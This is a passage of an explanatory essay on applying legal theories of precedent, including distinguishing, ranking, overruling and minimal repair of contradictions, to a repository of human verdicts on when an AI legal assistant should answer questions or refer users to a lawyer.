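|---|---|---|
| Answer if the law is settled and no criminal charges are possible | Yes | Yes |
| Answer if the law is settled and the user has named their state | Yes | No |
| Answer if no criminal charges are possible | No | Yes |

Only the first change meets both conditions. The second would leave no rule to justify the verdict in Case 1, because that user hadn't named their state. The third would extend the rule to users whose legal question is unsettled.

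Taken literally, Raz's conditions also permit an absurd distinction. The rule "Answer if the law is settled, unless the user has named their state" meets both conditions because it is narrower than the original rule and still supports Case 1. It would justify the panel's referral in Case 2 even if there had been no criminal charges, although naming the state is a reason to give a specific answer.

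John Horty's formal version closes this gap. The exception must be the reason for the new verdict, and a reason for referral can contain only factors that favour referral. In Case 2 as first recorded, the deadline was the only such factor. An exception for near deadlines would also apply to Case 1 and leave its verdict unsupported, so there was no legitimate way to distinguish the cases. An exception for possible criminal charges meets both conditions.

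In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proves that the reason model of precedent is equivalent to an apparently different account, in which courts modify earlier rules within limits like Raz's. Horty prefers to think of courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, case by case, rather than writing and amending rules.

With this equivalence, nobody has to draft a rule to find out whether a distinction is available. If the repository's existing entries are consistent, a program can add the new verdict with its reason and check for a contradiction. If there is none, a legitimate distinction exists. Otherwise, the deciding body must change its verdict or its reason, or ask someone with the authority to overrule the precedent.

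### The objection that some difference can always be found

Any two cases differ somehow, if only in their date. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that the freedom to distinguish therefore leaves precedent with no real force. In their view, Raz's conditions don't help, because a judge whose preferred rule fails them can always draft an equivalent rule that passes. Alexander (2011) compares three models of precedent in *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* and concludes that only one is both coherent and able to constrain later courts. Alexander and Sherwin argue that a precedent lays down a rule, which later courts must apply unless they have the authority to overrule it. They accept that this leaves no room for distinguishing.

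The objection has some force for a repository where reviewers can add factors freely. Suppose a reviewer adds a fact that is unrelated to the verdicts and true of a random half of the cases, such as whether the user's message contains an even number of words, and records it as favouring referral. A contradiction disappears whenever the referred case has the new factor and the answered case lacks it, which happens a quarter of the time. Ten such facts would remove about 94% of the contradictions (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and the repository would appear much more consistent.

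Adding a factor can never create a contradiction under the result model, so the test cannot catch a bad distinction, and other checks are needed.

Horty requires that a factor favour the verdict it helps to explain, and nobody could seriously argue that an even number of words favours referral. The constraint therefore depends on honest judgments about which facts are reasons. Alexander and Sherwin could reply that a motivated judge can usually find something that sounds like a reason. That seems true of a clever advocate with one case to win, but such reasons are harder to sustain across a whole repository, where the same factor applies to every other case.

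The Stanford Encyclopedia offers another answer. Later courts must treat the precedent as correctly decided, so they may distinguish it only if the new fact makes a stronger argument against the earlier outcome than the original facts did. Suppose the first dispute concerned shares and the second concerns land. That difference may be irrelevant to whether the recipient should return the property, and if so, a court that relied on the difference would in effect be treating the precedent as a mistake. This answer assumes that people can compare the strength of arguments across cases, which Alexander doubts is possible in general.

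Some legal theorists propose tighter limits. Raz suggests that a court should make only the changes the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts, and Frederick Schauer suggests a presumption against distinguishing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts don't follow either restriction, but a repository could adopt both. The crowd workers and experts who decided an earlier case will often still be available, so a developer can ask them whether the new fact would have changed their verdict, and follow the precedent if most say no.

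The best protection against a false distinction is to test it on other cases. If possible criminal charges justify referral in Case 2, they should make referral more likely in other cases too. A reviewer can look for stored cases that weren't used to form the explanation and that also involve settled law, a near deadline and possible charges. If eight out of ten of those cases received a specific answer rather than a referral, the charges probably don't explain the panel's verdict. If there are too few such cases, the reviewer can add possible charges to other questions and give them to judges who don't know what is being tested.

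A program can run a similar test on a larger scale. It records whether each case in the repository has the proposed factor and counts the contradictions that disappear. Then it repeatedly shuffles the factor among the cases at random, counting again each time. If half of the cases have the factor, removing a quarter of the contradictions is no better than chance. Removing 60% would be good evidence for the factor, especially if the reviewer thought of it while reading one half of the repository and the program tested it on the other half.

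### Whether language models can find the distinctions that matter

Reviewers will want a language model to suggest distinctions, since no one can reread thousands of pairs of cases. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested six models on this task, using factors from American trade secret law. Each test compared a precedent with a new dispute, each with four factors. A program calculated the right answers from fixed rules.

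The models first had to list the distinctions, meaning the factors that made the new dispute weaker than the precedent for the side that had won. All six got every list right.

They then had to judge how a given distinction could be used in an argument, with the help of a diagram linking each factor to the broader concerns it supports. A lawyer can downplay a missing factor if another factor in the new dispute effectively supports the same concern, and can emphasise the difference if none does. Suppose a past user was referred because of possible criminal charges, and a new user faces no charges but could be deported. Both facts may support the concern that bad advice could lead to someone losing their liberty, so the absence of charges might not justify a different verdict. The five models that reason before answering got between 64.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92.1% (GPT-5) of these tests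 right.

The last task was to find all the significant distinctions, those that one side can emphasise and the other can't downplay. Accuracy fell to between 11.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.0% for Qwen3 in reasoning mode. Without reasoning, Qwen3 got none right.

The scoring was strict, since one missing or extra factor made the whole answer wrong, but small errors adding up don't seem to explain the fall. If GPT-5 judged each of four distinctions correctly 92% of the time, it would get all four right in about 72% of tests, yet it scored lower than Qwen3's 34%. In one mistake the researchers traced, gpt-oss-120b called a distinction significant because it had missed another factor that supported the same issue through a different branch of the diagram.

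When judging single distinctions, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones, so a reviewer shouldn't trust a suggested distinction more because the model reasoned about it for longer. Harder questions may take longer and also cause more mistakes.

These models are more than a year old, and the best current ones would probably score higher. The test was easier than a reviewer's work in one respect, because the models received tidy lists of factors and didn't have to find the facts in a user's message, but harder in another, because they had to apply unfamiliar formal rules. The 2026 experiment on agents that release items from a queue was closer to ordinary use, and there a precedent led models to overlook a difference that was decisive under the written policy.

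A program produced the correct answers in the trade secret test, so a developer who has a diagram of factors and concerns could use the same kind of program for that step instead of a model. A model would be more useful for reading the two original texts and proposing facts that the entries leave out, like the police interview in Case 2. A wrong proposal does little harm at that stage, because the reviewer can still ask the judges about it and test it on other cases before changing either entry.

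## Using rank and recency to decide which verdict prevails

Some contradictions, like the one between Cases 1 and 2 as first recorded, remain after every attempt to distinguish the cases. Courts often settle such conflicts by looking at which court decided each case and when, without asking which decision was better.

### How courts rank precedents

Civil cases in England and Wales can reach four levels of court: the County Court, the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, which lawyers call vertical *stare decisis*. Some courts, including the Court of Appeal, must also follow their own earlier decisions, which is called horizontal *stare decisis*. The Supreme Court normally follows its own decisions but may depart from them when it thinks it right to do so. County Court decisions do not bind any court.

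The United States has a similar system. *Structure and Precedent* describes a standard model in which lower courts must follow the higher courts in their region, while a court's own precedents bind it more loosely.

Courts of equal rank can disagree indefinitely. American regional appeals courts don't bind one another, so two of them can give opposite answers to the same question until the Supreme Court takes up a case. In England this can happen within one court. Morgan (2012) points out that the High Court does not bind itself, and its judges can reach contradictory decisions without the later one overruling the earlier. County Court judges are then supposed to follow both. Morgan proposes that High Court decisions should not bind lower courts at all.

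### The rank-and-recency procedure

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, turn these practices into a procedure that a program could follow. Given a new case and the court that will decide it, the procedure has six steps:

1. Keep the earlier cases that are relevant to the new one. The procedure works with any test of relevance, but the worked example uses the result model's a fortiori test.
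2. Of these, keep the cases from courts whose decisions bind the present court.
3. Drop the overruled cases. A court overrules a relevant precedent by deciding a later case the other way, if it has the power to do so. Higher courts always have this power over lower ones. A court has it over its own decisions only under special conditions. The UK Supreme Court, for example, sits with more judges than usual.
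4. Drop any case that the present court itself decided per incuriam.
5. Of the cases that remain, keep those from the highest court.
6. Follow the latest of them.

The last step favours recent decisions because political, economic or social changes may alter a court's approach.

Lawyers call a decision "per incuriam" (Latin for "through lack of care") if it was made in ignorance of a binding precedent. The procedure has no information about what the judges knew, so it infers ignorance from the outcome. Roughly, a court decided a case per incuriam if it went against a binding precedent that it had no power to overrule, and no equally authoritative precedent of the same date or later supported its decision. A court may disregard its own per incuriam decisions, so a program may have to trace a chain of earlier cases to classify one. The program also can't distinguish a court that overlooked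 a precedent from one that defied it. A repository could do better by recording which earlier cases the judges saw.

In the worked example, *p*, *q* and *r* are factors for the plaintiff, and *t* and *v* are factors for the defendant. The cases are in date order.

| Case | Court | Factors for plaintiff | Factors for defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supreme Court | p | t, v | Plaintiff |
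| B | Court of Appeal | p, r | t, v | Plaintiff |
| C | Supreme Court, able to overrule itself | p, r | t, v | Defendant |
| D | Court of Appeal | p | t, v | Plaintiff |
| E | Court of Appeal | p, q | t | Defendant |
| New | High Court | p, q | t, v | ? |

Only A, D and E are relevant to the new case. B is not relevant because its plaintiff had *r*, which the new plaintiff lacks, and C is not because its losing plaintiff lacked *q*, which the new plaintiff has. A, D and E all come from courts that bind the High Court.

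A is no longer good law because the Supreme Court overruled it in C, where the plaintiff had an even stronger case and still lost. The Court of Appeal decided D per incuriam because D conflicts with C. It could therefore disregard D when it decided E, but the High Court can't, because a lower court must follow even a higher court's per incuriam decisions. E prevails over D because the same court decided it later, so the defendant wins.

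Without E, the High Court would have had to follow D and find for the plaintiff, even though D contradicted a Supreme Court decision. Di Florio and colleagues read English law as requiring this result, perverse as it may seem. In *Cassell v Broome*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, affirmed that the Court of Appeal could not disregard House of Lords decisions even if they were per incuriam.

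### When there is exactly one answer

Di Florio and colleagues prove that the procedure gives exactly one answer whenever at least one binding case survives the first four steps and no two survivors from the highest court count as simultaneous. The proof also assumes that the courts form a tree with a single court at the top, so that if two courts are both above the present court, one of them outranks the other.

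Two cases can count as simultaneous if courts decided them on the same day or in the same week, since the second court had no chance to read the first one's reasons. If two such cases conflict and no other precedent prevails over them, the procedure returns both outcomes. A court that chooses either one has not acted per incuriam, because either choice goes against a precedent.

Di Florio and colleagues also prove that if two surviving cases from the highest court conflict, at least one is per incuriam, assuming the a fortiori test and no simultaneous cases. The last step picks the later case even if that case is per incuriam, so the single answer it produces may be unsound.

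### Ranking the panel above the crowd

Suppose the expert panel ranks above the crowd, and the crowd ranks above the assistant. A new user has a settled question and a near deadline. Cases 1 and 2 are relevant, but Case 3 isn't, because it also involved a minor. Case 2 overruled Case 1, so the assistant follows Case 2 and refers the user to a lawyer.

The panel overruled the crowd's verdict in Case 1 by choosing the opposite verdict in a case to which Case 1 was relevant. It did not have to announce this, or even know that Case 1 existed. If it had to declare that it was overruling Case 1, it would at least have to read Case 1 before deciding.

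Overruling Case 1 also removes more precedent than necessary. Case 1 supported a specific answer for any user with a settled question and no minor involved, including users with no deadline. Case 2 has nothing to do with users who have no deadline, but overruling Case 1 leaves those users without precedent and raises the number of undecided situations from six to eight out of 16.

A developer can avoid this loss by treating one verdict as later than another only if its judges could have seen the other. If the panel had no access to the crowd's verdicts in March, Cases 1 and 2 should count as simultaneous, and Case 2 does not overrule Case 1. The panel's verdict still prevails by rank where both cases apply, but Case 1 continues to guide the assistant where only Case 1 applies. Dates also don't show whether the crowd workers in Feng and colleagues' design changed their view, because the workers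 judge independently.

The answer depends heavily on the ranking. The table shows what the assistant would do for the same user if the recorded dates are used.

| Ranking above the assistant | What happens to Cases 1 and 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel above crowd | Case 2 overrules Case 1 | Referral |
| Crowd above panel | Case 2 is per incuriam, and Case 1 prevails by rank | Specific answer |
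| One body that must follow its own verdicts | Case 2 is per incuriam, but prevails as the later verdict | Referral |
| Two bodies, neither above the other | Both verdicts stand | No single answer |

If one body had issued both verdicts, the answer would also depend on who handles the new user. The assistant would have to follow the March verdict, but the body could disregard it as per incuriam and give a specific answer.

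None of these rankings suits conflicts within the crowd. In the procedure, a body either has to follow its own verdicts or can overrule them, so if two workers disagree, the second has either ignored a binding precedent or cancelled the first worker's verdict. Neither fairly describes two strangers who answered independently. They are more like Morgan's High Court judges, who don't bind one another and can't cancel one another's decisions. A developer could treat each worker as a separate body of equal rank, or combine the workers' judgments into one verdict before ranking it.

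### Stricter duties towards higher bodies

Gabriel Broughton's *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* (2019) treats a court's duty to follow higher courts as different in kind from its duty to follow its own precedents. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the standard model lets a court modify a superior court's precedent as freely as its own, and no model that allows this can capture American doctrine. In Broughton's strict model, a precedent applies whenever its reason is present in the new case.

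An example from *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) illustrates the difference. A court decides that an airline did not discriminate when it refused to carry a passenger's leashed or caged pet crocodile, because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk. A later passenger wants to bring an assistance dog that also poses some risk. Under the ordinary reason model, the later court may find for this passenger, because the dog's role is a new factor. Under the strict model, a lower court could not, because the reason that decided the first case is present again.

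Probably not all vertical precedent is this strict. In *A Precedent-Based Critique of Legal Positivism*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2022) leave lower courts the usual option of distinguishing a precedent, which would let them treat the dog differently.

The strict duty would make short reasons even riskier in a repository. The panel recorded only the deadline as its reason in Case 2, so the crowd would have to choose referral for every user with a near deadline, including one who can't find a lawyer in time, even if the panel had never considered such a user.

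Broughton's model is also fragile. Di Florio and colleagues point out that if even one stored case violates the duty to a higher court, precedent can no longer force a decision in any new case. Their procedure discounts such a case as per incuriam, which seems far more practical for a repository with thousands of crowd verdicts.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* develops the 2024 procedure into a formal logic and corrects a weakness that let per incuriam decisions overrule precedents. A precedent that such a decision would have overruled now keeps its force. Suppose the developer, ranked above the panel, had ruled in February that a user with the facts of Case 2 should get a specific answer. The panel's referral in March would then be per incuriam, and Case 1 would again support specific answers for users with a settled question and no deadline. A user with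 a near deadline who hadn't named their state would still get a referral, because the developer's ruling would not cover them and the assistant would have to follow the panel even when the panel was mistaken.

The logic also has a formula for the claim that precedent forces a particular outcome. In principle, a program could use this formula to check a model's decisions against the repository, but the work is theoretical so far.

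A later version, *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026), ranks decisions issue by issue. In this version, a court first settles intermediate questions and then uses the answers to reach a verdict. A higher court can overrule a case on one of these questions without overruling it on the others. The expert panel could, for example, reject the crowd's view that thirteen days is a "near" deadline but keep its view of how much a near deadline matters. Some conflicts are negligible because the verdict is the same whichever way the court answers the intermediate question.

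### Who should outrank whom

In an AI repository, the candidates for the top position are the developer, experts, the public and the community that uses the assistant. Each has a different claim:

- The developer is responsible for the product and can see the whole repository, but it may prefer referrals because they reduce its legal risk.
- Lawyers know what happens when someone misses a deadline. That gives them authority over the likely consequences of an answer, and less over how much risk an adult should be free to take.
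- The public has to live with the assistant's behaviour.
- A local community knows its own norms better than any of the others do.

These claims don't support one ranking for every question. It might be better to rank the panel first on legal risk and the crowd first on what users find acceptable. Di Florio and colleagues hope to let authority vary with context in future work. But someone would then have to decide which kind of question each case raises, and courts have trouble with similar problems. *Structure and Precedent* discusses cases where the US Congress sends all challenges to a government agency's decisions to one regional appeals court. It is unclear whether that court's rulings then bind only the court itself or the whole country.

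The main argument for ranking is that it gives one answer, so two users in the same situation get the same treatment and the assistant doesn't have to reopen a question that a higher body has settled. Ranking also makes somebody accountable, because if the panel's verdict prevails, people who object to it know whom to persuade.

The main argument against deciding by rank is that it settles which verdict prevails without showing that the verdict is right, so a lower court can have the better argument and still lose. FindLaw recounts how an American judge reviewed the historical evidence and announced that the Supreme Court had misread it. A higher court reversed the judge's decision.

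The same thing could happen in a repository that ranked an unrepresentative panel first, because the panel's view would prevail no matter how many crowd workers disagreed. Experts may have good reasons to differ from the public, but their rank is not itself such a reason.

The standard ranking of American courts largely follows the path of appeals, so a higher court can review the decision it is asked to replace. A repository may lack this safeguard. The panel, for example, never reviewed Case 1. A developer who ranks the panel first should therefore let crowd workers and users send it contested verdicts, along with the crowd's reasons.

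Writing down a ranking also does not guarantee that anyone follows it. Hansford (2017), in *Vertical Stare Decisis*, finds a good deal of evidence consistent with the claim that higher courts' precedents constrain lower ones, but does not consider it conclusive. One difficulty is that a judge who obeys a precedent looks just like a judge who agrees with it. The two are easier to separate in a language model, because a tester can swap the names of the bodies that issued two conflicting precedents, leave the facts and verdicts as they were, and see whether the model's decision changes.

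### The rankings that developers already publish

Leading AI developers already rank sources of guidance, and the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec come closest to using both rank and recency. They generally place OpenAI's rules above the instructions of developers who build on its models, and those developers' instructions above users'. When two instructions conflict, the higher-ranked one applies, or the later one if they rank equally. But some of OpenAI's own rules are defaults that users can change, so the source of a rule doesn't fully determine its rank.

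Anthropic's 2026 constitution uses a less strict ranking. It generally gives Anthropic more trust than the businesses that deploy Claude, and those businesses more trust than users, but users keep some protections that the businesses can't remove. The constitution also takes precedence over Anthropic's more specific guidelines, so a newer guideline doesn't override it just because it is newer.

Both documents rank instructions and written guidance, which is different from ranking verdicts by different judges. When a user asks for an answer in French and then asks for English, the later message shows that the user has changed their mind, but a later verdict from another crowd worker doesn't show that anyone has. Recency is therefore a much weaker reason to prefer one verdict over another in a repository, except where the same body has knowingly reconsidered a question.

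### Communities with no common superior

Ranking can't settle a conflict between bodies that don't recognise a common authority. Suppose one online community decides that its assistant should give specific legal answers, and another decides that its own should always refer users to a lawyer. Neither has authority over the other, so the two policies can coexist indefinitely, like the decisions of two American appeals courts. The conflict does little harm as long as each assistant serves only its own community.

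A problem arises when one assistant has to follow both communities, for example in a channel they share. The 2024 procedure rules out this arrangement because it requires the courts to form a tree. The 2025 logic drops that requirement, but if two superior courts with no ranking between them disagree, it returns both outcomes, regardless of which verdict is later. The developer could end the conflict by placing itself above both communities, but it would then be imposing its own view on a question that each had already answered. A more modest solution is for the two communities to appoint a joint panel with authority over the shared channel only, and to keep their own verdicts everywhere else.

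## Overruling a verdict openly and repairing the record

Applying a ranking can cancel a verdict that nobody has reread. Alternatively, a body with the authority to overrule can compare the two cases, openly overrule one, and record its reasons. This takes more work than applying a ranking, and far more than editing a file.

### Deleting, relabelling or overruling

In Case 1, the crowd chose a specific answer because the law was settled, even though a deadline was near. A developer who concludes that this verdict was wrong could delete the entry, change the verdict to referral, or keep the entry and mark it as overruled.

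Machine-learning researchers have compared the first two options for "monotonic" data, in which a stronger case should never get a lower label. This is the same principle as a fortiori reasoning. Cano, Luengo and García (2018), in *Label Noise Filtering Techniques to Improve Monotonic Classification*, favour deletion because wrong corrections add new errors, though they grant that deleting many examples can shift the boundary between the classes. In the experiments in *Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints to Reduce Label Noise* (2016), however, relabelling almost always improved the data. Those data were artificial, so the researchers could know the true labels, but nobody has a list of true verdicts on when an assistant should answer a legal question.

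Relabelling also makes the record false. Case 1 would show the crowd choosing referral in January, but the recorded reason, settled law, would still support the original verdict. Somebody would have to invent a new reason for the crowd. Deleting the case avoids this but removes the evidence that anyone disputed the question. If another crowd gives the original verdict again next year, nobody will be able to look up how the last dispute ended.

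Courts publish their decisions, but they too can overrule without saying so. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court overruled a 2007 decision on the interest due when someone has to repay money received by mistake. The tax authority saved £4–5 billion, although it had not asked the court to overrule the decision, and the judges never mentioned the statement that governs when they may overrule. Burrows (2024), one of the tax authority's lawyers in that case and later a judge of the court, objects to this practice in *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*. He warns that if judges overrule implicitly, readers may also think a decision has been overruled when it hasn't.

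### What courts require before they overrule

For most of the twentieth century the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, could not overrule its own decisions. Its judges instead distinguished the decisions they disliked, sometimes on grounds so weak that the practice itself made the law less certain, as Reed explains in *Departing from Precedent* (2023). Without a procedure for overruling verdicts, a repository's reviewers would be tempted to do the same, adding factors until the contradiction disappeared.

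In the *Practice Statement (Judicial Precedent)* (1966), the House of Lords' judges announced that they would still normally follow their earlier decisions, but would now depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

The wording is broad, but the judges have applied it narrowly. Burrows counts 14 cases in which the House of Lords explicitly used the statement to overrule itself before the Supreme Court replaced the House in 2009, and only three more by March 2024. In the first, in 1972, a six-year-old boy had been injured on an electric railway line where the fence had been broken for months. The judges overruled a 1929 decision that occupiers of land owed trespassers no duty of care. When somebody asks the Supreme Court to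 overrule a decision, at least seven judges hear the case instead of the usual five.

The judges will not overrule a decision merely because they would now decide it differently. The main reason, which Reed gives, is that if a majority could replace one tenable view with another, a third panel could restore the first, and no question would ever be settled.

A repository would face the same risk. In the earlier example, 60% of people favour a specific answer and panels of five decide by majority. Two randomly drawn panels would reach opposite verdicts about 43% of the time, so if each new panel could overrule the last at will, that share of the verdicts that came up again would change. If overruling required six votes out of seven, only about 6% would change, and about four in five of those changes would be towards the answer most people favour.

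The disadvantage is that mistakes last longer. If the first panel had chosen referral, against the majority's view, a second panel of five would correct it 68% of the time. A panel of seven that needed six votes would correct it only 16% of the time.

Burrows reduces the English test to two questions: how clear it is in hindsight that the earlier decision was wrong, and how much disruption overruling it would cause. Reed adds that recent decisions tend to be easier to overrule because fewer people have relied on them. Burrows doubts that age itself matters. That seems right for repositories, where a model trained last week may depend on a verdict from last month.

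American judges use a longer list of considerations when deciding whether to overrule a precedent. According to a 2018 Congressional Research Service report, the US Supreme Court has required a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", beyond disagreement with the earlier reasoning. The report lists five considerations, each of which has a rough equivalent in a repository.

| What the court considers | What a repository could check |
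|---|---|
| Quality of the reasoning | Whether the judges gave a reason and had seen the opposing cases |
| Workability | How often raters agree when they apply the verdict to new cases |
| Consistency with related decisions | How many other verdicts contradict it |
| Changed understanding of the facts | Whether the law, or what the assistant can do, has changed |
| Reliance | Which later verdicts and models depend on it |

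The U.S. Supreme Court has never said how much weight each consideration gets, and its latest major overruling shows how much discretion that leaves. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. They found its reasoning poor, its rule inconsistent with later cases, and its scope so unclear that lower courts could not agree on which agencies it covered.

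The majority and the dissenters both considered reliance on the decision but reached opposite conclusions. Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner whom President Trump had fired, argued that Congress had relied on the decision when it created independent agencies. The majority replied that this kind of reliance was not legitimate. The dissenters pointed to reliance by ordinary Americans and regulated firms, and the majority answered that the public's interest in an accountable government favoured overruling.

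Judges may also be applying the test less strictly than they used to. At a 2005 hearing quoted by Washington Monthly (2026), John Roberts, now the chief justice, said it was not enough to think a decision was wrong. Michael Gentithes argues in the *William & Mary Law Review* that the court has since started to treat poor reasoning as enough to overrule a decision.

There is a good argument for letting repositories overrule more readily than courts. When an English court overrules a decision, the new rule also applies to past events, so it can upset a contract signed years earlier. A developer can apply a new verdict to future questions only, so the change won't expose users who followed the old answer to lawsuits. Most of the remaining disruption falls on the developer, who has to find everything that depended on the old verdict.

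### Calculating the smallest repair

Anyone can see which withdrawals would restore consistency among three cases, but with thousands, a program has to work it out. The program can represent each case as a point and each contradiction as a line between two points. The repository becomes consistent if, for every line, the verdict in at least one of the two connected cases is withdrawn. A set of points that touches every line is called a vertex cover, and the smallest vertex cover is the repair that withdraws the fewest verdicts.

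*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-complete for graphs in general, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the graph grows. But a contradiction always joins opposite verdicts, so when only two verdicts are possible, the cases form two groups and every line runs between them. Such a graph is bipartite, which makes the problem easy.

A matching is a set of lines that have no points in common. Each line in a matching needs its own withdrawal, so the smallest repair needs at least as many withdrawals as the largest matching has lines. Dénes König proved in 1931 that in a bipartite graph these two numbers are equal, so programs can quickly find the largest matching and derive the smallest repair from it.

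Under the reason model, the invented repository has two lines, one between Cases 1 and 2 and one between Cases 1 and 3. They share Case 1, so the largest matching has one line and the smallest repair is one withdrawal. The case withdrawn has to be Case 1, because withdrawing only Case 2 or only Case 3 would leave a contradiction.

*Two polynomial algorithms for relabeling non-monotone data* (Feelders, Velikova and Daniels, 2006) gives an example in which the obvious shortcut fails. Suppose Cases K, L and M have one verdict and W, X, Y and Z have the other. K contradicts W, L contradicts X, M contradicts Y, and Z contradicts K, L and M.

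The shortcut withdraws Z first because it has the most contradictions. That leaves three contradictions (K–W, L–X and M–Y), each needing another withdrawal, for a total of four withdrawals. Withdrawing K, L and M instead removes all six contradictions with only three. No repair could be smaller, because K–W, L–X and M–Y share no cases, so one withdrawal can't remove more than one of them.

Feelders and colleagues changed labels rather than withdrawing cases, but the calculation is the same, because the cases outside the smallest repair can keep their labels and the rest can always be given new labels that fit. In their experiments, the shortcut did almost as well as the exact method, needing the same number of changes on 18 of 24 artificial datasets and at most one more on each of five real datasets.

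The exact method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of cases. Pijls and Potharst (2014), in *Repairing non-monotone ordinal data sets by changing class labels*, shorten this by leaving out cases that contradict no others. If 500 of a repository's 10,000 cases contradicted another case, the cube would fall from a trillion to 125 million.

The method of Feelders and colleagues also handles more than two verdicts if they form a scale, for example from most to least cautious. The five response templates that Feng and colleagues used don't quite form one, because a follow-up question has no obvious place on a scale like that. A developer could still use the fast calculation by comparing two templates at a time.

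Even if nobody carries out the smallest repair, its size shows how many verdicts must be wrong. If the entries are complete and each question has one right answer, every line in the matching contains at least one wrong verdict, so the seven cases above contain at least three. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (2025) uses the term "optimal monotone error" for the size of the smallest repair, which is also the fewest recorded verdicts that any consistent rule can disagree with.

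### Why the smallest repair can be the wrong one

The calculation counts verdicts regardless of how people reached them. Suppose an expert panel judges one question correctly, and a crowd worker misreads ten GPT-4-generated variants of it for the same reason. If all ten of the worker's verdicts contradict the panel's, the smallest repair is to withdraw the panel's verdict and keep the ten mistakes.

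The smallest repair removes even more minority verdicts than the older methods for removing suspect cases. In the earlier example of 80 specific answers and 20 referrals, nearest-neighbour editing left about two referrals. If all 100 cases record the same facts, each referral contradicts every specific answer, so the smallest repair withdraws all 20 referrals.

There may also be several repairs of the same size. Pijls and Potharst call a repair "optimistic" if it keeps the higher labels and "pessimistic" if it keeps the lower ones. Under the result model, the only contradiction in the invented repository is between Cases 1 and 2, and withdrawing either one removes it. Withdrawing Case 2 makes the assistant more forthcoming, and withdrawing Case 1 makes it more cautious, so a program that picked one arbitrarily would set a policy nobody had chosen.

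Weights can correct some of this. Each verdict gets a weight for how serious its loss would be, and the program looks for the repair that loses the least total weight, as in *On the monotonization of the training set* (2007). The calculation is still fast for bipartite graphs. Under the reason model, the choice is between withdrawing Case 1 and withdrawing both other cases.

| Weight of Case 1 | Weight of Case 2 | Weight of Case 3 | Cheapest repair |
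|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Withdraw Case 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Withdraw Case 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Withdraw Cases 2 and 3 |

The second row gives the panel extra weight for expertise. The third also gives Case 1 extra weight, which might be fair if 25 people had discussed it for an hour while one person decided Case 3 in a minute. Weights are less strict than a ranking, because a large enough crowd can outweigh the panel. But if the panel's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the crowd's verdicts, the program will never withdraw a panel verdict to keep crowd verdicts.

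No formula gives the right weights, and a developer who tries several sets until the preferred verdict survives is still choosing the verdict, but hiding that choice. It would be better to fix the weights in advance, then check whether small changes to them alter the repair. If they do, people should rehear the cases.

Some contradictions don't require anyone to withdraw a verdict. If the crowd confirms that the minor mattered in Case 3 and restates its reason, the line between Cases 1 and 3 disappears. Cases 1 and 2 are then tied, even under the reason model, because the argument for withdrawing only Case 1 depended on the incomplete reason in Case 3. Reviewers should look for missing facts and hasty reasons before they run the calculation, and treat its result as a list of cases to rehear.

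### What else depended on the verdict

A withdrawn verdict may have shaped later ones. Suppose the crowd decided two more cases after June and cited Case 1 in both. Withdrawing them automatically would be too harsh, since each may be right for other reasons. A program can first check whether another standing precedent forces the same verdict. If one does, the verdict can stay and the entry can cite that precedent instead. Otherwise, the case should go back to the people who decided it, with a note that Case 1 no longer counts.

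This is possible only if judges record which earlier cases they relied on. Similarity is a poor substitute, because two crowds can reach the same verdict independently.

The body that overrules a verdict should also say how far its decision reaches. In *Slaughter*, the majority expressly left open what would happen to the Federal Reserve and to judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. The overruling still had effects outside the courts. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) write in *Summer 2026 Fourth Edition Update Memo* that it led them to postpone the next edition of their administrative law textbook by a year.

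An assistant that retrieves cases when it answers stops using Case 1 as soon as the repository stops supplying it, but a model trained on Case 1 keeps what it learned until it is retrained. Until then, the developer can put the new verdict in the prompt, but has to test whether this works. The most informative test cases are those where the old and new verdicts lead to different answers, which here means cases with a settled question, a near deadline and no minor. If the model still gives specific answers in these cases, the overruling has not changed its behaviour.

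Leaving Case 1 out of the next training run may not be enough, because other training examples may repeat its reasoning. Including Case 1 with the decision that overruled it might teach the model more, but a developer would need to check that the model learns the correction and not the original verdict.

### Citators and version records

Lawyers use citators to check whether a case still stands. A citator is an index that lists the later decisions citing a case and shows how each one treated it, for example by following, distinguishing, criticising or overruling it. Shepard's Citations, the best-known American citator, dates from the nineteenth century. Its modern version and its main rival, KeyCite, put a warning symbol beside a case that a later court has overruled.

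Labeling a verdict "valid" or "invalid" would not be enough. In December 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), had to decide how to treat *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court had rejected the precedent's reasoning but twice expressly declined to overrule it, so the lower court still had to apply it as best it could. The accurate label for the next six months was "discredited but binding".

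Judges can also reject an explanation but keep the rule it supported. In the 1970s the House of Lords held that council building inspectors owed a duty of care to tenants whose building had defective foundations. In 1990 it rejected the general test for negligence used in that decision. Burrows explains that the duty survived until the court overruled the decision in another case later that year. A repository should therefore record the verdict, the factors that justify it and any further explanation separately. For instance, a later panel might agree that a near deadline justifies referral but reject the first panel's explanation of why.

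Suppose a joint panel of three experts and four crowd workers rehears the dispute in September and overrules Case 1. The updated record might look like this.

| Field | Entry for Case 1 |
|---|---|
| Original verdict | Crowd, January: specific answer, because the law is settled |
| Status | Overruled in September, for future questions |
| Decided by | Joint panel, six votes to one |
| Cases compared | 2 and 3 |
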